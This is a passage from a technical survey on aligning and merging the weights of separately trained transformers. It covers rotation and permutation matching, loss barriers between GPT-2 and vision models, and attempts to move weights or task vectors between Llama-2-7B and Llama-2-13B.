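In the expanded square, only the term $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(O^\top R_B^\top R_A)$ depends on $O$. If $R_B^\top R_A=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the minimum is at $O=UV^\top$, so a single decomposition gives the exact answer.

The rows for the neurons correspond only once the neurons are in matching order, but comparing neurons to find that order requires knowing the rotation. The token embeddings, whose rows correspond from the start because both models use the same tokenizer, provide a starting point.

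With $O$ fixed, ordering the neurons is again a linear assignment problem. If $u_i$ holds neuron $i$'s incoming weights and $v_i$ its outgoing weights, both as row vectors, the similarity to maximize is

$$S_{ij}=\langle u_i^A,\,u_j^BO\rangle+\langle v_i^A,\,v_j^BO\rangle$$

To match attention heads, the procedure rotates model B's products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ into A's coordinates, then pairs the heads to minimize the total squared difference between the two models' products. It alternates between using the new orders to compute a better rotation and using that rotation to compute new orders. Theus and colleagues found that on small vision transformers, which process images cut into patches, the barrier stopped falling after five rounds. When they allowed only reorderings of the residual stream, extra rounds brought no significant improvement.

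Each step of this loop is exact, but the joint problem is NP-hard, so the loop can stop at a suboptimal solution. More fundamentally, closeness in weights is only a proxy for low loss. A small error in a direction the model relies on heavily can do more harm than a larger error elsewhere, but the sum of squares counts all directions equally. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) also reports that weight matching depends on the larger weights, which appear late in training, so it performs worse than activation matching on untrained networks.

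### Learned matching

Learned matching minimizes the loss of the averaged model directly. Theus and colleagues start from the result of weight matching and then repeat the following steps:

1. Turn a set of unconstrained matrices into the nearest permutations and the nearest rotation.
2. Apply these to model B, and average the result with model A, using a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Measure the averaged model's loss on a batch of training data.
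4. Adjust the unconstrained matrices by gradient descent to lower that loss. The weights of the two models themselves stay fixed.

A permutation cannot change gradually, so it has no true gradient. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the rounding to a permutation had not happened.

This procedure needs the most resources because it requires training data and enough computing power to run and differentiate the averaged model. Theus and colleagues used a quarter of a pass over the training text to align their language models, compared with five passes to train each one.

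The result also depends on the starting alignment. The vision transformers reached a barrier of zero on test data within one or two passes over the data when they started from weight matching, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when they started with no alignment. The averaging weight matters too. Always using 0.5 gave a low loss at the midpoint but a high loss on either side, while sampling from the whole range 0 to 1 gave a high barrier around the midpoint.

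Another risk is that the fitted transformation may work only for the pair of models it was fitted to. Theus and colleagues cite an analysis of reordering methods by Ito and colleagues, which found that when models B and C are each aligned to A, weight matching is more likely than learned matching to leave B and C aligned with each other. Anyone with models trained from three seeds can check this after the first two alignments, without fitting anything further.

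Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, an idea from optimal transport in which one neuron may be spread over several. These often lowered the loss at the midpoint between their vision transformers. But soft permutations don't exactly preserve what model B computes, so part of the improvement may come from changing the model.

### From the permutation conjecture to BERT

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that for any two sufficiently wide networks, there is very probably a reordering of neurons that makes the barrier between them small. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) restates the conjecture in this form.

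Sharma and colleagues point out that the 2021 paper formally conjectured something stronger than this. In the weak version, each pair of networks may need its own permutation. In the strong version, each network has a single permutation that connects it to all the others, so one could average ten models as easily as two. They found that experiments up to 2024 supported only the weak version, and only for sufficiently wide networks.

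Most of that support came from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2022), which introduced the permutation-only form of weight matching and connected separately trained image classifiers with no barrier. Success depended on the networks' width. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, reordering lowered the barrier enough only when ResNet-20 was 32 times wider than usual and VGG-16 was four times wider.

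Verma and Elbayad extended the idea to language models by merging all ten pairs of their five MultiBERTs. Aligning the neurons and the heads cut the perplexity of the midpoint model almost sevenfold compared with plain averaging, but the barrier remained large. With the neurons aligned, the barrier was 4.31 when they averaged the attention weights without aligning them, 4.13 when they matched coordinates only within heads of the same index, and 3.71 when they also allowed heads to be reordered.

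The residual stream was the main obstacle. When Verma and Elbayad reordered only the stream, the barrier was between 7.3 and 7.6, depending on which layers' activations they used, compared with 4.95 when they left the stream in its original order. They attribute this to every layer having to share one permutation, which leaves few options. That can't be the whole explanation, because the barrier rose to 9.38 when they allowed a separate permutation at each point, although this also stops the transformed model from computing the same function as the original.

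A likelier reason is that the coordinates of two separately trained residual streams differ by something like a rotation, which no reordering can undo. BERT is a poor model for testing this because it normalizes the stream after each addition. Its learned scale factors therefore act on the stream itself and can't be folded into the next matrix, as they can in GPT-2, so rotating the stream is no longer an exact symmetry.

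### Two small GPT-2 models

Theus and colleagues tested the rotation on their two small GPT-2-style models, trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They ran the same comparison on small vision transformers, with four seeds on each of two image datasets. The table gives the barriers, with the language results also converted to perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The conversion assumes the losses are in nats, as is usual, so a barrier of $b$ multiplies perplexity by $e^b$.

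| Method | GPT-2 barrier | Perplexity multiplied by | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.35 | 77 | 1.69 | 2.46 |
| Activation matching | 4.04 | 57 | 1.27 | 2.11 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 1.58 | 4.9 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the two language models each have a perplexity of 30, the worst model on the line between them has a perplexity of about 2,300 with plain averaging and about 45 after learned matching. Learned matching removes nine tenths of the loss barrier, but the worst model is still clearly worse than either original.

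Weight matching with a rotation did as well as learned matching without one, although weight matching uses no text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the right kind of transformation. Activation matching did poorly, but Theus and colleagues took that method from Verma and Elbayad, who only reorder the residual stream, so the comparison doesn't show that activations are a worse guide than weights. One could also solve the Procrustes problem on activations to find a rotation.

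They then found that learned matching left the orders of neurons and heads from weight matching essentially unchanged, so the improvement came almost entirely from the rotation. A rotation of a high-dimensional space turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle. In the rotation found by weight matching, these angles were spread evenly around the full circle, as they are in a random rotation. The further rotation added by learning had most of its angles within 45 degrees of zero. Theus and colleagues call this a minor adjustment, although turning a vector by 45 degrees moves it by about three quarters of its length. They conclude that a better way to compute the rotation from the weights alone might close most of the gap.

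The language result comes from a single pair of models, so the table could not include error bars. Zhang, Kim and colleagues have since repeated the experiment in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), using models of about 30 million parameters and five seeds on each of five text datasets. They measured a barrier of 0.34 on BookCorpus, a little lower than the original 0.41. The barrier ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 on the other datasets, so both the partial success and the remaining barrier are reproducible.

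It is unclear why the barrier vanishes for images but not for text. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) also notes that vision models seem easier to align. The two experiments differ in several ways. The vision models predict one of 10 or 100 classes, while the language models predict one of 50,257 tokens. The vision models were also aligned for five passes over the data, compared with a quarter of a pass for the language models. Some of the remaining 0.41 may be due to unfinished optimization.

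Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure as rewriting each attention head as its two products, $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, before aligning the models. In a head of dimension 64, each product has rank at most 64, but the average of two such products can have rank 128. The averaged models along the path may therefore not fit back into the original architecture, which matters to anyone who wants to use one.

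### What modern architectures change

Most language models released since GPT-2 (2019) use rotary position embedding, grouped-query attention, gated feed-forward blocks and RMSNorm, and each of these requires changes to the matching steps.

Rotary position embedding makes the comparison of heads depend on the distance $\tau$ between tokens. It rotates coordinate pair $c$ by $\cos(\omega_c\tau)\,I+\sin(\omega_c\tau)\,J$, where $\omega_c$ is the pair's speed and $J$ is a quarter turn, so the matrix that determines the attention score is

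$$\sum_c\Big[\cos(\omega_c\tau)\,W_{Q,c}W_{K,c}^\top+\sin(\omega_c\tau)\,W_{Q,c}\,J\,W_{K,c}^\top\Big]$$

Weight matching for GPT-2 compares only the value of this sum at $\tau=0$. For two heads to agree at every distance, both products must agree for every pair of coordinates. A head with 128 coordinates has 128 products to compare, whereas a GPT-2 head has one, so a false match is much less likely. Comparing them takes little compute because each product is built from matrices only two columns wide.

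In grouped-query attention, any reordering must keep together the query heads that share a key and value head. If a layer has 32 query heads in eight groups of four, there are about $4\times10^{15}$ allowed orders, compared with $2.6\times10^{35}$ if the heads could be reordered freely. The two-round method of Verma and Elbayad fits this case well, with the first round matching query heads within every pair of groups and the second matching the groups.

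In gated feed-forward blocks, a neuron's up weights $u$ can have any scale and sign as long as its outgoing weights $d$ compensate. Two identical neurons can then look different, or even opposite, if one compares $u$ or $d$ separately. With $g$ for the gate weights, a similarity that avoids this is

$$S_{ij}=\cos(g_i,g_j)+\cos(u_i,u_j)\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

because a change of sign or scale cancels in the last product. The gate weights have no such freedom, so they must match in sign and size. Before averaging the two models, one also has to bring the scales of $u$ and $d$ into agreement.

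Leaving RMSNorm's learned factors in place rules out most rotations. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that only signed permutations remain, which reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of any of them. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have the same factors in all the normalization layers, and he found no such pair in the five public models he checked. With LayerNorm, any sign flip must apply to every coordinate.

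Methods that only reorder coordinates miss these sign flips. If coordinate 17 in one model is the negative of coordinate 203 in the other, their correlation is $-1$, the lowest possible, so a procedure that maximizes total correlation will avoid pairing them. To measure the effect, Sweeney scrambled the order and signs of coordinates in RMSNorm models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to recover the original order. Ordinary matching recovered just under half of it, as expected if half the signs had flipped. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation recovered all of it.

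Sweeney also compared models from separate training runs, where no exact answer exists: Alibaba's Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and two versions of TinyLlama. A signed permutation of the whole stream predicted activations on new text worse than a constant did. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had the same counterpart across different sets of prompts. This fits the BERT result that individual coordinates of the stream mostly don't correspond between runs. It doesn't rule out a correspondence after rotation, so for weight alignment it is better to fold the learned factors away first. Sweeney's restriction to signed permutations matters when carrying over something tied to particular coordinates, such as a list of the most important ones.

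### The largest language models aligned so far

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) take account of most of these features and report the largest alignments to date. For language models with 160 million parameters, they report near-zero barriers on text from Wikipedia, which they believe is the first such result at that size. For models with a billion parameters or more, they report "only small loss barriers". They also aligned large vision transformers, and accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark stayed above 69% along the whole path.

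Their method begins with weight matching and keeps the resulting orders of neurons and heads fixed, because learning them is inefficient in large models. Given that learning hardly changed these orders in the small models, little should be lost. The training adjusts only the continuous parts: the rotation and overall scale of the stream, and the maps inside the heads. For the rotation they use the Cayley transform

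$$Q=(I+S)(I-S)^{-1},\qquad S^\top=-S$$

which gives a valid rotation for every such $S$. This avoids the step of rounding to the nearest rotation, which made training unstable in their experiments.

The main novelty is that both models change. Earlier methods held model A fixed and moved model B towards it, which Li and Shen think restricts the search. In principle it does not. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two transformations. Each is a linear map on the weights that leaves the function of any model unchanged, so

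$$\lambda\,g_A\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\,g_B\theta_B=g_A\big(\lambda\,\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\,g_A^{-1}g_B\,\theta_B\big)$$

The model on the left computes the same function as the model in brackets on the right, where only B is transformed. Transforming one model can therefore achieve any barrier that transforming both can. Sharma and colleagues make the same observation for permutations.

So any advantage from moving both models must come from making a good solution easier to find. If a better search brings the barrier close to zero at 160 million parameters, then the search was probably responsible for some of the older 0.41 barrier between two much smaller models, and better alignments of that pair may exist. Sharma and colleagues say that failing to find a suitable permutation is no evidence that none exists.

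The public seed repeats of Pythia, one of the families that Li and Shen use, stop at 410 million parameters. Before accepting the claim for a larger pair, such as two billion-parameter models, one has to establish that the models started from different random weights. The ancestry tests of Zhu and colleagues can settle this with little compute.

### Does the optimizer matter?

Most language models have been trained with AdamW, which scales the update of each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, instead makes the singular values of each update matrix roughly equal. In theory, if training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ converges, AdamW limits the largest single weight to $1/\lambda$, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each matrix to $1/\lambda$. So two models trained on the same data could end up in different regions of weight space just because they used different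 optimizers.

Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset for a two-neuron network on which AdamW and Muon converge to different perfect solutions, and they prove that every path between the two reaches a loss of at least one half. But in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, all the solutions that satisfy one optimizer's limit form a single connected set.

When two of their GPT-2 models were trained with the same optimizer, the straight-line barrier between them was similar whether that optimizer was AdamW or Muon. On BookCorpus, the barrier was 0.34 with AdamW and 0.32 with Muon. The largest difference was on enwik8, a sample of Wikipedia, where the barrier was 0.26 with AdamW and 0.18 with Muon.

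They also report much lower barriers, about 0.05, along a bent path that runs from model A to a third set of weights and then to the aligned model B. They train the third set to keep the loss low. This is weak evidence that the models' weights correspond, because the third set has as many free parameters as each model, and earlier work had already found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. The straight-line figures are the ones to compare with other alignment results.

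The comparison between an AdamW model and a Muon model also uses the bent path. Its endpoints have losses of 3.51 and 3.48, and the highest loss among the points shown is 3.55, so the barrier at those points is at most about 0.06. Along the path, the stable rank of a weight matrix, which measures how evenly its singular values are spread, rises from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. A straight-line barrier for such a mixed pair would be more useful, because models from different developers may well differ in their optimizer. Until someone measures it, both models in a seed pair should use the same optimizer.

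### Width can remove the barrier without any alignment

Wider networks are easier to connect, and the usual explanation is that they offer more permutations to choose from. Ito and colleagues tested this by widening several image classifiers by a factor of 16 or 32 and averaging separately trained pairs without aligning them. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The loss barrier was below 0.1 in every case after they rescaled the merged model's outputs by a single fitted number. Permuting by weight matching made the barrier larger in three of four cases, and even a random permutation did little harm.

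Their explanation is that the merged network runs both models side by side. In a very wide network, each model's weights act on only a few of the available directions, and the directions used by two separate models barely overlap. Averaging halves each model's weights, so after $\ell$ layers the output is approximately

$$f_\ell\Big(x;\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big)\approx\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{\ell}\big(f_\ell(x;\theta_a)+f_\ell(x;\theta_b)\big)$$

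The merged network's output is the sum of the two models' outputs, shrunk by a constant. Rescaling corrects the shrinkage, so the merged network behaves like an ensemble. The effect disappears when weaker weight decay during training lets the weights spread over more directions.

The early successes may not show that the two models' neurons correspond. *Git Re-Basin* needed a ResNet-20 with 32 times the normal width to reach a low barrier, and Ito and colleagues reached one at that width without permuting any neurons. A low barrier between such wide networks could also mean that the models interfere little with each other when their weights are combined.

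The small GPT-2 models are far from this regime, since plain averaging multiplied their perplexity by 77. Large language models are much wider, but they are also deeper, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) cites results on image classifiers in which connectivity improves with width and worsens with depth. Experiments are needed to determine which effect dominates in a language model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. A study at that scale should therefore report the barrier after alignment alongside two baselines, the barrier for plain averaging and the barrier for a randomly rotated and reordered copy of one model. Only the difference between the aligned barrier and these baselines can count as evidence that the weights correspond.

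## Aligning models of different width and depth

Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B come from the same developer and share a design and a tokenizer, but their corresponding weight matrices all differ in shape.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 40 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Feed-forward neurons per layer | 11,008 | 13,824 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 40 |
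| Size of each head | 128 | 128 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,000 |

A layer here means one attention block and the feed-forward block after it. The 7B model has 352,256 feed-forward neurons in total and the 13B model has 552,960, so a one-to-one matching would leave at least 36% of the larger model's neurons unmatched. Before applying the matching procedures for models of the same shape, researchers have to decide how to map a narrow residual stream into a wide one, what to do with surplus neurons and heads, and which layers to compare.

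### Fitting a narrow model into a wide one

A rotation cannot change the number of coordinates, but it has a natural extension to streams of different width. For a narrow stream of width $N$ and a wide one of width $M$, Theus and colleagues use a rectangular matrix $O$ with $M$ rows and $N$ orthonormal columns, so that $O^\top O=I_N$. It places the $N$ directions of the narrow stream inside the wide one and keeps all lengths and angles. A stream vector $x$ becomes $xO^\top$, and the weights of the narrow model change as follows:

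$$W_{\text{embed}}\to W_{\text{embed}}O^\top,\quad W_{\text{out}}\to W_{\text{out}}O^\top,\quad W_{\text{in}}\to\sqrt{\tfrac NM}\,O\,W_{\text{in}},\quad W_{\text{unembed}}\to\sqrt{\tfrac NM}\,O\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

As with a square rotation, the $O$ in each input matrix cancels the $O^\top$ in the stream. The square root corrects for RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A vector of the same length with more entries has a smaller root mean square, so its normalized version is longer by a factor of $\sqrt{M/N}$. Going from 4,096 to 5,120 coordinates, that factor is 1.118, and multiplying the input matrices by 0.894 cancels it. As before, one must first fold RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the input matrices.

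Llama-2-7B's residual stream can be widened from 4,096 to 5,120 numbers, the width of Llama-2-13B, leaving 1,024 directions empty and the model's output exactly the same. Llama-2-13B generally can't be narrowed to 4,096 directions without changing its output, because narrowing discards whatever the model keeps in the other 1,024. The output would stay the same only if the model never used them. An exact comparison therefore has to use the larger model's coordinates.

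Finding $O$ is still a Procrustes problem. The rows of $R_S$ and $R_L$ are corresponding weight vectors from the small and the large model. If $R_S^\top R_L=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the compact singular value decomposition, the best map is $O^\top=UV^\top$. The token embeddings again give a starting point.

### Surplus neurons and heads

The simplest way to handle the 2,816 surplus neurons in each layer is to drop them. A rectangular version of the assignment problem pairs each of the smaller model's 11,008 neurons with a different neuron in the larger model and leaves out the ones that fit worst. This is enough to measure how well the two models correspond, but it is a poor choice for averaging them because removing a fifth of a layer's neurons damages the larger model.

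Enlarging the smaller model is safer. One can add idle neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, or copy a neuron with its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights between the copies. Both methods leave the output unchanged for any activation function. One can also add idle copies of attention heads, and because heads in the two Llama models have the same size, matching them requires no other new method.

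Soft matching, based on optimal transport, spreads the neurons of one model over those of the other. Given a cost $c_{ij}$ for matching neuron $i$ of the small model to neuron $j$ of the large one, it looks for the plan $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}c_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_jT_{ij}=\frac1{11008},\quad\sum_iT_{ij}=\frac1{13824}$$

Each small-model neuron then covers 1.26 large-model neurons on average. Because this is not a whole number, some positions in the enlarged layer must hold a blend of two or more neurons. The activation function is nonlinear, so averaging the incoming weights of two neurons does not average their outputs, and the enlarged model no longer computes quite the same function.

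Theus and colleagues used soft permutations to align vision transformers of equal width. Training on mixtures from the whole line between the two models could better preserve the transformed model's function, but it tended to reduce the improvement at the midpoint.

### Which layers to compare

If layers keep their order, there are about 77 million ways to pair the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B with 32 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B. One doesn't have to try them all. Let $s(i,j)$ be the similarity between layer $i$ of the small model and layer $j$ of the large one, and let $D(i,j)$ be the best total similarity for pairing all of the first $i$ layers with some of the first $j$. Then

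$$D(i,j)=\max\{D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)+s(i,j)\}$$

Layer $j$ either has no partner or is the partner of layer $i$. Filling in a 32-by-40 table gives the best pairing, in much the same way that biologists align two DNA sequences. The pruned Llama models are a good check on this procedure because the ancestry tests of Zhu and colleagues have already recovered most of their true layer pairing.

There is some evidence that corresponding layers come in the same order in both models. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the chat versions of the two Llama models had similar activations at similar relative depths, and that the most similar layers matched up almost in sequence from shallow to deep. But pairing whole layers cannot represent a computation that takes one layer in the small model and two in the large one.

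A model can also be made deeper without changing its output, because a layer whose output matrices are zero adds nothing to the residual stream. Inserting eight such layers into Llama-2-7B gives it 40 layers. The two models then have equal shapes, but eight layers of the larger model are paired only with layers that do nothing. Averaging the models at equal weight at least halves the output weights of those eight layers.

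### Reasons to expect a correspondence, and reasons for doubt

Theory gives one reason to expect models of different widths to learn similar things. With ordinary settings, a very wide network either trains unstably or learns while its neurons barely change from their random starting state. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to scale the initial weights and learning rates with width so that neurons keep learning features at any width. With this scaling, networks approach a common limit as they get wider.

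Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested how soon this happens in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023). Early in training, wide networks of different widths had the same loss curves, made the same predictions on individual test examples, and had consistent internal representations. On a simple image task the agreement lasted throughout training, but on ImageNet and language modelling the differences grew as training went on. Some of the difference came from the random initialization and disappeared when they averaged the predictions of several networks, but an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one.

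This theory is weaker support for weight alignment than it may seem. It treats the neurons of a wide layer as being like random draws from a distribution, with a wider layer containing more draws. Two layers can agree closely in their overall statistics, and therefore in what they compute, even if no neuron in one closely matches a neuron in the other. The theory also assumes fixed depth and a scaling that published models don't necessarily follow.

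The main reason to doubt that models of different sizes can be aligned is that larger models perform better. Llama-2-13B-Chat scores 52.90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, while Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 44.20. Some of what the larger model computes must therefore be missing from the smaller one, and the features and layers responsible may have no counterpart there. The smaller model may also use one neuron for several functions that separate neurons perform in the larger model. A realistic hypothesis is that the smaller model's weights correspond to part of the larger model's. A fair score would then measure how much of the smaller model has a counterpart in the larger one.

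### Vision transformers of width 256 and 512

Theus and colleagues tried the rectangular map on image classifiers. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a residual stream of 512 numbers, twice the width of their other models, and aligned them with the narrower ones. With both weight matching and learned matching, the loss rose notably near the smaller model. They report that learned matching still gives "zero-loss interpolation paths" if the mixture moves towards the larger model.

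Linear mode connectivity requires low loss along the whole line between two models. Good performance only on the part near the larger model doesn't meet that definition and is much easier to get, because any mixture close enough to a model performs about as well as that model, whatever is at the other end. The result would be informative if low loss extended much further from the larger model than it does with a randomly placed copy of the smaller one. Theus and colleagues show loss curves for this experiment but give no barrier values, and the smaller model's own loss may account for some of the rise in loss at its end of the line.

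The geometry of the map suggests why the mixture has to favour the larger model. After expansion, the small model has zero weights in half of the 512 directions. If the larger model has weight $\lambda$ in the mixture, its matrices both write to those directions and read from them at $\lambda$ times their original strength. Ignoring normalization, a signal that passes through them keeps $\lambda^2$ of its size, which is 25% at the midpoint and 81% at $\lambda=0.9$. This loss occurs even if the small model corresponds perfectly to part of the large one. The straight-line barrier is a poor measure of alignment across widths because it reflects this weakening of the larger model's extra capacity as well as any failure of alignment.

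The experiment shows that one can build and train a rectangular alignment, and that some mixtures of the two models work. It does not show to what extent the small network's weights reappear in the large one. It also involves only small image classifiers, which were much easier to align than language models when the widths were equal.

### Moving weights from Llama-2-13B to Llama-2-7B

*Neural Incompatibility* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether moving weights from a large language model into a small one improves the small model, as it should if those weights are meaningful in the small model's coordinates. The experiments used the chat versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B and measured performance on MMLU, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval and MBPP).

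They first tried adding the models' weights without alignment. They chose 32 of the larger model's layers, shrank their matrices to fit the 7B model, and added the result to its weights. They tried the top 32 layers, the bottom 32 and a random 32. To reduce the width, they tried principal component analysis, a related method called whitening, and a linear map fitted between the two models' token embeddings. Every combination seriously damaged performance. Several brought MMLU down to 22.95, no better than guessing among four answers. Seeking, a method from earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, did the least harm. It keeps the submatrix whose weights matter most to the loss on a task. With it, MMLU fell to 38.50 and MBPP to zero.

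This failure is weak evidence about whether the weights correspond. The experiment added a block of the larger model's own weights, with some entries above 1, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight by less than about 0.002. Adding values that large would probably break a working network whatever coordinates were used. Selecting rows and columns of a matrix also assumes that individual coordinates of the residual stream are meaningful, but the streams of separately trained models seem to differ by something like a rotation.

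Their own method, LaTen (short for "locate, then align"), is more careful. It scores each neuron in the larger model by how much adding its output to the residual stream raises the log-probability of the correct token:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v)=\log p(w\mid h+v)-\log p(w\mid h)$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's contribution, $h$ is the stream before it, and $w$ is the token. Tan and colleagues use the scores to choose layers and neurons, and they transfer only 10% of the neurons in each layer. A small two-layer network then converts the weights of these neurons into an update of the right shape for the 7B model. They train this network for two to eight steps, on fewer than about 130 examples, to lower the loss of the updated model, with a penalty that keeps the update small.

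The table compares LaTen with LoRA fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices added to them.

| Treatment of Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.20 | 16.07 | 14.05 | 17.80 |
| Unaligned 13B weights added (Seeking) | 38.50 | 7.28 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| LaTen | 44.40 | 20.47 | 14.63 | 18.20 |
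| LoRA from a random start | 49.73 | 26.51 | 14.22 | 15.60 |
| LoRA started from 13B weights (Seeking) | 49.60 | 28.23 | 15.44 | 20.60 |
| LoRA started from its own weights (PiSSA) | 49.77 | 29.32 | 16.26 | 21.40 |
| *Llama-2-13B-Chat, for comparison* | *52.90* | *20.55* | *18.75* | *19.20* |

LaTen avoids the damage, but only the GSM8K gain is large. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the improvement there amounts to one more problem solved. The average gain over the four benchmarks is 1.4 points. (The paper gives 1.86, which is the same total divided by three.)

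The GSM8K gain is harder to dismiss, since LoRA from a random start reached only 16.35 with the same small set of examples. But Tan and colleagues say that finding the best checkpoint took multiple experiments, which may have inflated the result. They also report no control in which the converter receives random numbers or weights from the 7B model itself. The converter learns from the updated model's loss, so it might find a helpful update whatever its input. When they repeated the test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, moving weights from the 3B model to the 1.5B model, GSM8K rose only from 62.02 to 62.32, about four problems out of 1,319.

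### Why a better source should have helped

Tan and colleagues then replaced the general 13B model with code specialists. WizardCoder-13B-Python scores 56.71 on HumanEval, three times the score of Llama-2-13B-Chat. With WizardCoder as the source, LaTen left the 7B model at 14.02, which is no gain and is below the 14.63 it reached with the general model. CodeLlama-13B-Python, which scores 47.56, also gave 14.02. On MBPP, the 7B model scored 18.60 with WizardCoder as the source and 17.80 with CodeLlama, the same as the untreated model.

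This test is good because it changes the source's skill and almost nothing else. The specialists have the same shape as Llama-2-13B and descend from it, so their weights should still be in nearly the same coordinates, and an alignment that works for the general model should work for them too. If the transferred weights carried knowledge of programming, a source with far more of it should have helped more. The source's skill made no difference, which is what we would expect if the gains came from training the converter.

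The experiments with LoRA support the same conclusion. Starting from WizardCoder's weights gave lower scores on both programming benchmarks than starting from the general model's. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 24.52 when it started from the weights of a mathematics specialist that itself scores 53.15, and 26.51 when it started from random weights. The 7B model's own weights were the best starting point on all four benchmarks.

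The result is strong evidence against the claim that LaTen moves knowledge, but weaker evidence against the existence of some other map that could move it. A specialist's skill may be spread over more than the 10% of neurons that LaTen moves, or the converter may need more than a few training steps to find the right map.

### Is the gap "unbridgeable"?

The full title of the paper calls the gap between model sizes "unbridgeable", a much stronger claim than the experiments support. They cover one pair of Llama sizes in detail and one pair of Qwen sizes on a single benchmark. Tan and colleagues say that limited equipment restricted them to models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also did not search for a rotation of the residual stream together with a matching order of neurons and heads, the approach that removed most of the barrier between small GPT-2 models.

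They also have no control for seed, and two 7B models trained from different seeds might be just as incompatible under these methods. It would be more accurate to conclude that no one has yet moved useful weights between these two models without further training.

Gu and colleagues replied with a method called SemAlign, which transfers activations and leaves the larger model's weights where they are. It chooses the 32 layers of the 13B model that matter most to a task and pairs them in order with the layers of the 7B model. To translate a vector between the two streams, it uses the shared vocabulary. Each token has a direction in each model, computed from the unembedding matrix. SemAlign expresses the 13B vector as a coefficient $a_i$ for each of the 32,000 tokens, then builds a 7B vector from the same coefficients:

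$$\tilde h=\sum_{i=1}^{32000}a_i\,s_i^{\,7\mathrm B}$$

It then trains the 7B model one layer at a time with LoRA, from the shallowest to the deepest. Each layer learns to reproduce the pattern of similarities between tokens given by the translated vectors, and a further term in the loss pulls the model's output probabilities towards those of the 13B model.

SemAlign reached 50.30 on MMLU, 19.21 on GSM8K, 17.34 on HumanEval and 18.78 on MBPP. Its MMLU and HumanEval scores are well above LaTen's, and its GSM8K score is slightly below. It also did better than LaTen with specialist models as sources. HumanEval rose to 20.12 with CodeLlama and 19.46 with WizardCoder, both higher than with the general model. But almost all of the specialists' advantage was lost in the transfer, and WizardCoder was the less useful source despite being the stronger specialist.

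These results come from a single run, and much of the improvement comes from ordinary training. LoRA from a random start reached 49.73 on MMLU without help from the larger model, so SemAlign's lead over plain fine-tuning is about half a point, although the two may not have used the same amount of data. Gu and colleagues compare SemAlign only with Seeking and LaTen. They don't report results for a version that keeps the term for output probabilities but removes the layer-by-layer alignment. That version would be standard distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the internal alignment contributes.

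SemAlign shows that a small model can learn from a large one's activations, which is compatible with the claim that their weights don't correspond. The two papers' findings about activations don't necessarily conflict either, because they compared different activations. Tan and colleagues found low similarity between the outputs of individual weight matrices, while Gu and colleagues found high similarity between whole layer outputs, which include everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

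### Moving a fine-tuning update instead of whole weights

A more modest goal is to transfer only the weight changes from fine-tuning. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) presents Theseus, a method that gives a formula for carrying a task vector from model A to model B when their weight matrices have different shapes.

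Take one weight matrix in model A, and let $\tau_A$ be its part of the task vector. Run $m$ tokens through A before fine-tuning and store the inputs and outputs of this matrix as the rows of $H_{\text{in},A}$ and $H_{\text{out},A}$. The update changes the outputs by $H_{\text{in},A}\tau_A^\top$. Rinaldi and colleagues describe its effect by the table

$$G_A=H_{\text{in},A}\,\tau_A^\top\,H_{\text{out},A}^\top$$

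in which entry $(i,j)$ measures how far the change at token $i$ points in the direction of the original output at token $j$. This table has $m$ rows and $m$ columns whatever the width of the model, so one can ask for an update $\tau_B$ that produces the same table in model B.

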